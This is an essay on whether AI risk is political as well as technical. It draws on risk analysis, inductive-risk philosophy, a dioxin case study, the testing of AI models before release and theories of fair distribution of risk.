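# Whether AI Risk Is Political as Well as Technical, and Who Benefits from Its Regulation

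## What it means to say a risk is political

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can refuse loans unfairly or help a criminal write malicious software, and some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable one could escape human control. Governments have begun to make rules about these dangers, and the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) publish their own safety policies. People disagree about how large the risks are and about whether that is a purely technical question. Some think engineers and statisticians should measure the risks and then give the results to politicians. Others argue that AI risk is political from the start, because assessing it requires taking a position on power, on who gains and loses, and on who may decide.

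The phrase "AI risk is political" can carry at least five claims:

- Political conditions cause the risk. Rivalry between firms or states, weak law or concentrated ownership makes a harmful outcome more likely.
- Estimating the risk requires value judgements. Evidence alone does not fix the answer.
- Harms and benefits fall unequally. The people who suffer from a system may not be the people who profit from it.
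- People dispute who has the authority to set limits. A company, a regulator, a parliament and the people at risk may each assert it.
- Talk of safety serves political ends. Someone invokes danger to win a market, a budget or an argument.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Proving that a company exaggerates a danger for profit, for example, does not establish how the harm would be divided between rich and poor.

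### Scenario, probability and consequence

Most technical work on risk starts from a definition that two American engineers drew up in the nuclear industry. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took a risk analysis to be the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

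*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, still gives this as the more general definition, alongside the simpler one, expected loss.

A model that is good at finding flaws in software might help an attacker. In an example with invented figures, analysts foresee two scenarios for the coming year. Unskilled criminals use the model to extort small firms, with probability 0.5 and damage of $2 million, or a skilled group brings down a regional power grid, with probability 0.001 and damage of $1 billion. Multiplying probability by damage gives $1 million in both cases. Kaplan and Garrick thought this multiplication misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to keep the list of scenarios and draw a curve from it showing the probability of suffering at least a given amount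 of damage. In this example, that probability is 0.501 for $2 million, if the two events exclude each other, and 0.001 for $1 billion.

No such list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an American study of reactor accidents said they feared the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that no accident outside the listed scenarios has happened in all the years of operation so far. That is good evidence for a type of power plant with decades of records, but very weak evidence for an AI model that came out last month.

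Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of a state of knowledge, so a risk depends on what the observer knows. A man who does not know that someone has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching inside. But they held that two rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at the same estimate. This is the best starting point for arguing that risk estimates do not require value judgements. It gives much less support to the view that the estimate can settle policy, because Kaplan and Garrick also insisted that a risk can be acceptable only when considered with the costs and benefits of the option that brings it.

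### Assessing a risk and managing it

That last point became administrative doctrine in the United States two years later. Congress had asked for a study of how federal agencies judged carcinogens and other health hazards, and the resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Applied to AI, risk assessment means estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, while risk management means deciding what to do about it. In the example, estimating the chance that criminals succeed with the model is risk assessment, and deciding whether the company should withhold the model is risk management.

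The committee wrote that wherever the data ran out, assessors had to choose among possible inferences, and that policy choices as well as scientific judgements could enter there. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and asked agencies to state in writing the basis for each one. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because the two activities need to inform each other. Philosophers discuss a related difficulty called inductive risk, which is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, with the consequences that follow.

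Regulators must make some choices before they measure a risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists five tasks that every risk-based regulator must perform, drawn from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: define to whom or to what a risk exists, decide how much of it is tolerable, assess it, sort it into a category, and assign institutions and resources to that category. Fry concludes that the notion of risk is itself normative and tends to reproduce existing views about whose interests matter. The list supports the first claim more firmly than the second, because a regulator can define who is at risk broadly as well as narrowly.

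Once a government has decided to act, it has a handful of instruments:

- Disclosure rules oblige a developer to publish or report certain information, such as test results or accidents.
- Rules on testing before release require someone to check a system before customers get it, as the European Union's AI Act does through its "conformity assessment" for high-risk systems.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as training a very large model, to anyone who lacks an authority's permission.
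- Liability makes those responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards.
- Preemption means that a national law overrides the laws of states or regions on the same matter, so it determines which government may use the other instruments.

### One model, several positions

In the earlier example of a model that might help an attacker, a security engineer might believe the company released it early because a rival was about to release its own. That engineer accepts that political and economic conditions cause part of the risk, and many specialists would agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks, among other risks, above 10% even with pragmatic countermeasures in place. They attributed much of this to economies of scale in computing, the advantages of access to models, and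 commercial and political power reinforcing each other. These are informed opinions about the causes, not measurements of them.

The same engineer can agree with Kaplan and Garrick that everyone who sees the test results should reach the same probability of a successful attack, and so reject the claim about value judgements. The engineer can also accept that a hospital with old software will suffer more than the company that sells the model, and still think the company has every right to decide what it sells.

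A developer of small, freely available models might hold nearly the opposite view, that the danger is slight and its cause technical, since the flaws were in the software before any model found them. The developer objects that the company set its own limits and now cites the danger when it asks for rules that small firms cannot afford to follow. The complaint about authority has some merit. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. This establishes who decided at OpenAI under that policy, but not who should decide. Even if the developer is right about the company's motives, that does not change how likely the two attacks are.

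The claims are connected, though. Someone who thinks that an estimate contains value judgements will soon ask whose values they are, which is a question about authority. Unequal harm also raises that question. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, distinguishes "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate safety concerns near-term risks from existing systems, which a country can partly handle with its present regulatory tools. Structural safety covers such things as the centralisation of power, and no national parliament can secure it alone. A government in that position has a reason to contest the authority of foreign developers that a government hosting those developers does not have. But this reason does not logically commit anyone to contesting that authority, and someone can recognise the unequal harm and still prefer to let the developer's experts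 set the limit.

### From Winner to Lazar and Nelson

The idea that a technology can be political long predates the debate about AI. Its best-known statement, the political theorist Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), describes two ways this can be true. First, a design can settle a dispute in somebody's favour. Winner's example was the low overpasses on Long Island. According to the account he followed, the planner Robert Moses had them built that way so that buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers, could not reach the public beaches. Second, a technology can require a certain political order, as the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the bridge story in 1999, noting that the law already kept buses off such parkways, but Winner's distinction does not depend on it.

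*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) broadens this idea and applies it to AI safety. It argues that any technological system is "inherently political" and needs continuing public participation to be safe for everyone it affects. Winner had called only particular technologies inherently political, and his example of the bomb does not support the broader claim, which needs its own argument.

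In 2023, as Britain prepared to host a summit on AI safety, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, used this tradition to criticize research priorities. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, that this means studying the risks of an AI system within the larger systems of people and institutions to which it belongs.

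Someone taking a technical approach to the model in the example would measure how often it complies with a request to break into a network, and look for ways to make it refuse. Someone taking a sociotechnical approach would also ask whether hospitals can afford to repair the flaws the model finds, whether defenders get access before attackers do, and what the company earns by releasing it this month. Engineers have thought this way about aircraft and chemical plants for decades, in a discipline called system safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on it to argue that safety belongs to a whole system of machines, operators and organisations, and that a reliable model is not necessarily a safe one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls a claim that a component is safe "merely technical artifice" if it is made without a context of use.

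The approach also involves asking where the list of scenarios came from. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote in 2025, for listing risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how it was negotiated. At a Stanford workshop, the researcher Marie-Therese Png went further and argued that power shapes what counts as a risk (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

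A more surprising contribution at that workshop came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a technical researcher. He and Simon Zhuang had proved a result about an agent who cares about several independent features of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises hard enough for those features will make the rest worse, until the outcome is arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the single agent with a group of people who each care about different features. If the designers leave one person's concerns out of the goal, that person ends up worse off than before. Members of the audience doubted how well this fits real systems, where features often depend on one another and the conclusion may fail. Even so, the mathematics behind a standard argument for worrying about runaway optimisation also gives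 a reason to worry about whose concerns the goal excludes.

Technical work is still necessary. If a model's refusals fail half the time, studying hospital budgets will not fix them. The "only" in Lazar and Nelson's thesis is best read as meaning that technical work is not enough by itself. This fits Lazar's call at the workshop for deep technical work together with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

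### The case for a narrow definition

Some researchers oppose broadening the term "AI safety". They want it to name one well-defined technical task, keeping advanced systems from causing a catastrophe, and want other problems to have other names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of human extinction from AI for many years, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Albergotti points out that the American agency for workplace safety protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to retrain the unemployed or cut carbon emissions as well. Albergotti argues that an office responsible for every harm from AI would do none of the work well, and that quarrels over the politics of chatbots could weaken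 the support it needs for preventing a biological attack. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly feared that if companies use alignment methods mainly to make products inoffensive, people who dislike the products may turn against alignment itself. Casper quotes and shares this fear in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, but denies that work on existential risk is separate from work on present systems.

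Nelson replied to Albergotti that academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly, and that the British government narrowed the definition in 2023. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found research on a wide range of risks under that name. But the review drew mainly on peer-reviewed literature, and much of the research on extinction circulates on web forums, so the field looks broader in such a sample than its members might recognise. In any case, past usage does not determine what the term should mean from now on.

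*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Its best argument is that the narrow definition separates harms that have the same cause. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training data contained. The paper also argues that a broad field would reduce harm more effectively, because it would rank projects by their merits and give work on catastrophes no automatic priority. This argument is weaker because it stipulates that the broad field ranks projects well and that narrower fields exclude some good ones, which almost guarantees that the broad field comes out ahead. Albergotti worried that a real agency with a broad mandate would not behave like this idealized field.

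Each camp distrusts how the other defines AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that limiting the term to future catastrophes lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Yudkowsky guesses that scholars of bias broaden the term to suppress efforts against extinction. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, distrusts even the broad definition. When Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, Chen objected that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

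The same ambiguity appears in policymaking. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety issues. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead limited its main duties to preventing mass casualties and comparably grave harms.

Choosing a definition of AI safety does not settle most of the five claims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the term broadly but still exclude many questions of power and legitimacy, because such questions do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. And someone who reserves the term for preventing extinction can consistently believe that commercial rivalry makes extinction more likely and that no company has the right to risk it.

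## Value judgements inside an estimate of risk

If Kaplan and Garrick were right that identical evidence leads rational observers to the same probability, assessors with opposite politics could still produce the same estimate. The main challenge to this view is the argument from inductive risk, which applies even to a scientist with no prejudices, because it concerns a decision that evidence alone cannot settle.

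Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense of "bad".
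5. Scientists, in their role as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

An inspector should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, although the statistics work the same way for both. Statisticians often test at the 5% level, which means that when there is no real effect, chance will produce an apparent one up to one time in twenty. According to a textbook of the day that Rudner quoted, there was no strict theoretical justification for that figure.

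The philosopher Carl Hempel gave "inductive risk" its name and limited the scope of the argument. In *Science and Human Values*, Hempel (1960) separated rules of confirmation, which specify how far evidence supports a hypothesis, from rules of acceptance, which specify how much support is enough. Values have no place in confirmation. If a scientist argued that a belt of radiation surrounds the earth, and cited rocket measurements, established theories and the judgement that it is good to discover the truth, colleagues would dismiss the last item as irrelevant. Rules of acceptance do depend on values, because they can lead scientists to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one, and judging whether a rule is adequate requires deciding how bad each error is. Hempel added that in pure research, where no practical application is in view, the relevant goal is reliable and systematic knowledge.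 Ethical and economic consequences become relevant when somebody is going to act on the result.

So even on this view, caring about a danger does not make it any more probable.

### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, built on Hempel's limit by distinguishing two roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is the reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. It plays an indirect role when it only affects how much evidence someone demands, given that they might be wrong. Douglas allows direct roles in choosing what to study, ruling out unethical methods and deciding how to use the results. She allows only the indirect role when scientists gather and interpret data, because wanting something to be true is a bad reason for believing it.

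Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into a computer network. Values play a direct role if a tester records a doubtful run as a failed break-in because the company wants to launch next week. They play an indirect role if a tester asks for more runs before calling the model harmless because a mistake would hurt hospitals. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce, since someone who wants to launch can demand overwhelming evidence of danger and call that rigour. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that the distinction fails altogether. Fixing the standard of evidence before the results come in would remove some of the opportunity for abuse, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

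### Three readings of the same rat livers

Hempel had placed inductive risk at the end of an inquiry, when a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis. Douglas argued that it also arises earlier, in the choice of method, the description of data and the interpretation of results. Her example was dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study published in 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats one of three daily doses for two years and compared them with rats given none. Regulators relied heavily on the study's findings about liver tumours in the female rats.

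Control rats develop tumours too, so toxicologists must decide how large a difference between dosed and control rats to attribute to dioxin. A stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only a better experiment reduces both errors, and a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million. False alarms burden industry with needlessly strict regulation, while missed dangers lead to weak regulation that harms public health. Anyone who chooses the significance level deliberately has to weigh these harms against each other.

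The data needed judgement as well. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue three times: first for the original study, then in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted these numbers of rats with liver tumours:

| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control group) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
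| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In 1990, the seven pathologists used a newer classification of liver abnormalities but still disagreed, so they voted and called agreement among four of the seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after their report. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread their errors evenly across the groups, but it could not fully work here because the livers at the two higher doses also showed visible signs of poisoning. Most of the borderline cases were in those two groups, so a pathologist who counted every borderline case as benign could foresee that this would make dioxin look safer.

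All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the control group, but the size of the effect differed. At 10 nanograms, the excess over the control group was about 30 percentage points in 1978, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. These figures show that experts had to use judgement and that their judgement mattered to regulators. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee the consequences of an error ought to consider them. Her conclusion does not require that anyone's values caused the differences, and the figures do not show that they did.

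The results also left open whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. At 1 nanogram the rats had no significant excess of tumours. Some toxicologists inferred that such a dose exists, since the tumours at higher doses might be a by-product of liver poisoning, which small doses do not cause. Others pointed out that the groups were too small to rule out a small risk. If dioxin gave each rat an additional 1% chance of a tumour, there would be a 60% chance that it caused no tumours in a group of 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60), yet the same effect would be serious in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels of dioxin about a hundred times higher than countries that did not.

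### When to act as if a danger is real

"Strong enough" can be expressed as a number in the simplest case, where there are two possible acts and the danger is either real or not. The rule comes from Jeffrey (1956), who opposed Rudner's argument. He noted in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that to choose between two acts, it is enough to know how much better or worse one is than the other in each possible state of the world, and how probable each state is.

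Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and *C*_FN the cost of a missed danger (a false negative), each measured against what the right choice would have brought. Someone who acts as if the danger is real loses *C*_FP if it is not, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. Someone who ignores the danger loses *C*_FN if it is real, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × *C*_FN. Acting is the better choice when

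*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

*p*\* depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If both errors are equally bad, *p*\* is 50%. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, *p*\* is 5%.

Suppose that in a few of the company's test runs, its model gets most of the way into the practice network and then stalls, and the records don't show whether it lacked the skill or the testers' software got in the way. Two outside assessors study the records and agree on a 5% probability that the model can carry out a complete attack. One works for a group of hospitals and the other for a security firm that wants to use the model to find and repair flaws. Both count the loss from delaying a harmless model as 1. The hospital assessor puts the loss from releasing a dangerous one at 99, which gives a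 threshold for delay of 1 / (1 + 99) = 1%. The security firm's assessor puts it at 4, which gives 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. At 5%, the hospital assessor therefore wants a delay and the security firm's assessor wants a release. The figures are invented, but they show how people can agree about the evidence and still act differently.

They would give the same advice, without changing their values, if further tests pushed the probability above 20% or below 1%. Douglas likewise accepts that scientists gain little by considering the consequences of error when the chance of error is tiny.

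The formula also simplifies the decision by putting every kind of loss on one scale, adding up losses that may fall on different people, and considering only two options, a full release and a delay. Suppose the company could first release the model to vetted defenders only. This would cause a loss of 0.1 if the model is harmless and prevent nine-tenths of the damage if it is dangerous. For the hospital assessor, the expected loss from this option is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 9.9 = 0.59, against 0.95 for a delay. For the security firm's assessor, it is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.115, against 0.20 for a full release. Both should now recommend the limited release, although neither the probability nor anyone's values have changed.

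### Report the probability and accept nothing

Jeffrey could accept that example and draw the opposite conclusion, because both assessors arrived at 5% and their values entered only when they gave advice. In his view, a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and Rudner was wrong to assume that scientists accept or reject them.

His argument for this uses Rudner's own point about the seriousness of mistakes. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus doesn't specify whether a doctor will give the vaccine to children or a vet will give it to monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, it will serve one of them badly, but if it reports a probability, each can apply a suitable threshold. The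 difficulty is greater for scientific laws, because people use them in countless decisions where mistakes differ in seriousness.

Rudner had foreseen this move. He replied that determining the probability to be 5% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 5%, which takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, revived Rudner's reply as a regress. She argued that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong and someone must judge whether the chance of that is acceptable, so the value judgement only moves back a level. She wrote that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics had not addressed the problem. Jeffrey had addressed it, though in only a few sentences.

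The regress is weaker than it looks. Suppose an assessor thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. For choosing between two acts, this is equivalent to a probability of 5%, because 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%. The assessor can use that number without accepting any further hypothesis about it, including one about how reliable it is.

But Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it would be hard to apply even with one. For a new AI model with no record of accidents, two competent people may well start from different assumptions and report different probabilities. Their disagreement would not by itself show that values influenced the estimates, but it does mean that an assessor told to report the probability still has many choices to make.

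### Believing and acting

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that scientists accept hypotheses without thereby committing themselves to act on them. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) opposed the view that accepting a hypothesis is just acting on it in pursuit of some objective. He interpreted two statistical procedures in a way that allows a scientist to accept a hypothesis as a matter of belief. Homeowners can believe that their house will not burn down this year and still buy insurance. Similarly, the hospital assessor can believe that the model is incapable of a complete attack and still recommend a delay.

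This is a good answer to the claim that the consequences of an error should change what a person believes, but it helps less when a scientist is speaking to a regulator. Publishing the sentence "this model is safe to release" is an act, whatever its author privately believes, and other people will rely on it. Douglas makes this point about the authority of science, arguing that when scientists affirm something, others treat it as settled and can get hurt if it is wrong. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about advisers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

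Douglas's moral premise is that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to think about foreseeable mistakes. Emergency rooms tolerate many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to convict fewer innocent ones. Douglas also considers handing this duty to outside overseers, but they would have to follow the research at every stage and would often miss what insiders can see. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a question hardly anyone outside Los Alamos could have thought of. One of them, Hans Bethe, calculated that the probability was vanishingly small.

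### Neutral inference and explicit values

MacGillivray (2019) objects on more practical grounds in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. He accepts that values determine which risks to study, how to frame them and what to do about them. But he thinks that when assessors weigh evidence, estimate quantities and choose between models, they should aim only to describe the world accurately. He would keep the values in a separate, explicit decision analysis, where analysts list the options, calculate the consequences, state how much each consequence matters and rank the options by an agreed rule.

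He argues that Rudner's followers wrongly write as if an assessor decides whether a substance is safe and a regulator then bans it or does nothing. American law once treated food additives roughly this way, under a clause that declared an additive unsafe if it caused cancer at all in people or animals. The approach broke down when chemists found many more carcinogens in food, of very different strengths. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each available measure would achieve. The consequences of overestimating a flood risk, for instance, depend on whether the government responds by moving a town or by improving its evacuation plan. An assessor who adjusts the estimate in advance to allow for the consequences of error cannot know which ones to allow for, and the limited release in the example above raises the same problem.

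For choices of model and data, MacGillivray recommends using several models, testing how much the answer changes with each assumption, and reporting results for every reasonable way of processing the data. For the rat livers, this would mean publishing all three columns of the table. This advice would have eased much of the dispute about dioxin. It also protects against a danger that Douglas's view creates. An assessor may raise an estimate out of caution and pass it to a regulator who adds another margin for caution, and nobody can tell afterwards how much of the final figure is evidence.

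Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some versions of the argument from inductive risk, and that philosophers have relied too often on a crude picture of policy. They reply that formal methods still require choices that the methods themselves don't determine. Someone has to decide which models to use, how many, and which data are reliable enough to count as evidence. Even a probability can be wrong, and an analyst has to choose how many sources of error to consider before stating it and how precisely to state it. A vaguer claim is less likely to be wrong but also less useful. MacGillivray himself admits that analysts can rarely describe all the sources of uncertainty formally, and that their effort to do so should be in proportion to the problem.

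That last admission matters most, because how much effort a problem deserves depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Hicks and colleagues are less convincing when they treat every such trade-off as an appeal to social values, since an analyst may drop a model simply because it predicts badly.

MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to weigh social consequences at all. Hicks and colleagues answer that the values could come from the public or its representatives rather than from the scientists. Who may set the threshold is a question of legitimacy. Scientists cannot avoid some value judgements, but that does not give them the right to make those judgements for everyone.

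Uygun Tunç and Tunç raise a more basic objection. They hold that the argument adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible, and that scientists who let social values settle a dispute may close it too early, when further evidence would have led them to agree. This is persuasive for questions that can wait for more evidence. They also note that if the argument applies only to policy advice, and perhaps to research done in a hurry, the ideal of value-free science stays mostly intact elsewhere. Testing an AI model before its release is both, so even this narrower argument would apply to it.

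### Choices in testing an AI model

None of these philosophers wrote about AI evaluations, the tests that developers and outside bodies use to find out what a model can do. But Jeffrey's objection removes one value judgement from these tests, because testers need not declare that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. They can instead report how often the model succeeded and how probable they think a real attack is. If a run is hard to score, they can give the results with it counted as a success and as a failure.

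Assessors must choose the tasks before they can report a success rate. If the practice networks all resemble a modern bank's, assessors will learn little from the results about a hospital with 20-year-old software. A defender of neutral inference can fairly easily accept that values guide this choice, since MacGillivray already allows them to determine which risks an assessor studies. Choosing tasks in order to study particular risks gives values one of the direct roles that almost everyone permits.

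Elicitation is a harder case. It means getting a model to show what it can do, through better instructions, additional software tools, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt. It will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Testers who stop early will tend to underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve. Testers who train the model heavily for the task may overestimate the risk, because they can teach it a skill that no ordinary user would get out of it. So the amount of effort testers put in shifts the balance between missed dangers and false alarms, as the significance level did in the dioxin study.

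Testers should report their effort along with the result, as Jeffrey would ask. But they also have to decide when to stop testing, and under his own rule for rational choice that decision depends on the costs of error. The two assessors in the earlier example both start at 5%. If they had to choose now between delay and release, the hospital assessor would do better to delay, at an expected cost of 0.95, and the security firm's assessor would do better to release, at an expected cost of 0.20. A test that settled the question for certain would save each of them exactly that amount. If the test costs 0.5, half as much as a false alarm, the hospital assessor should run it and the security firm's assessor should not, even though neither has accepted a hypothesis or let a wish affect a probability.

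A policymaker could take over part of this decision by setting a testing budget and a minimum level of effort in advance, but only for the choices the policymaker can foresee. A tester might notice on the last afternoon that the model keeps failing at the same trivial step, and would still have to decide whether to repair the software and start again. Testers who decide differently will end up with different evidence, and Kaplan and Garrick required agreement only from observers with the same evidence.

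## Who bears the harm and who receives the benefit

Assessors with the same evidence and probability estimates can still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, because an estimate of total harm does not show who would be harmed.

Suppose a city is choosing between two designs for a power plant. A tall chimney would spread the smoke over all million inhabitants and give each a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from it. A short chimney would keep the smoke in one district and give each of its thousand residents a 1-in-100 chance. The city should expect ten deaths either way. If the deaths are independent, Kaplan and Garrick's curve of probability against damage is also nearly the same for both designs. The standard deviation is 3.16 deaths with the tall chimney and 3.15 with the short one, and the chance that nobody dies is below 1 in 20,000 in both cases. But each resident of the district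 would face a thousand times more risk under the short chimney than anyone would under the tall one.

How much that matters depends partly on who lives there. If the thousand residents are plant employees who know the danger, earn extra for it and could easily find other work, the short chimney may be the better choice, because the tall one would endanger a great many people who never agreed to the risk. If they are tenants who gain nothing from the plant and can't afford to live elsewhere, their staying is poor evidence of consent. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* lists considerations of this sort, including whether people accept a risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them and what advantages the activity has. The figure of ten deaths doesn't measure any of these.

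### When one person may endanger another

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the principle that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others put their health or property at risk. Other considerations can override this right, and he tries out rules for when they do.

Hansson would permit exposing a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which that person benefits. The person exposed must benefit because a rule that permitted any risk with a greater total benefit would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. But they need not benefit from each risk they face. Requiring that would end road traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive to work. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another, and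 all of them gain from the freedom to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when someone lives near a factory whose products they never use but uses the products of another factory that endangers somebody else. The system must also be equitable, because otherwise a society could keep one class safe while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside that society.

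Under this rule, the city may build the short chimney only if the district gets a fair share of the benefits, either from the plant itself or from risks that other people bear. The tall chimney can also break the rule if the owners live abroad and export the electricity, because a million people would then each face a small risk without benefiting.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and he does not say what makes a system equitable. A company could defend almost any burden by describing the system broadly enough. It could argue that the residents who dislike the smoke also enjoy the hospitals and cheap goods of an industrial economy. Still, the rule requires the plant's owner to justify why these particular residents should face the risk, even if the risk is small compared with the benefit.

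### The argument for totals

Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, can answer with one of Hansson's own examples, a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, the repairman has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. If the manager releases the gas outside, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repair and 10 with the release. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still spare the repairman, out of fairness and respect for his rights. But the people the gas would kill are individuals too, and sparing the repairman leads to about nine more deaths on average. It is hard to see why those deaths should matter less because nobody can name the victims in advance.

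*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) defends a related distinction between risks to people who certainly exist and risks to people who may not. Contractualism is the theory that an act is permissible only if it fits principles nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose someone must either point a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected loss is the same. Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and has a claim to a justification, while the box may contain nobody to justify the act to. Even if this is right, the distinction does not favour the repairman, since the 10,000 neighbours certainly exist too.

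Comparing total expected harm also works well over many decisions. Hansson accepts that if a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, compulsory belts will almost certainly save lives. A government that minimises expected deaths in thousands of such decisions will end up with fewer deaths.

The economist John Harsanyi's argument for the same conclusion, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), appeals to fairness. In it, a person chooses for the city without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone in it. Under the short chimney, they have a 1/1,000 chance of living in the district and, if they do, a 1/100 chance of dying, so their overall risk is 1/100,000. Their risk under the tall chimney is the same, so they have no reason to prefer either. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice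 in which the choosers don't know the probabilities. He concluded that they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. If a position includes the danger a person lives with, this favours the tall chimney.

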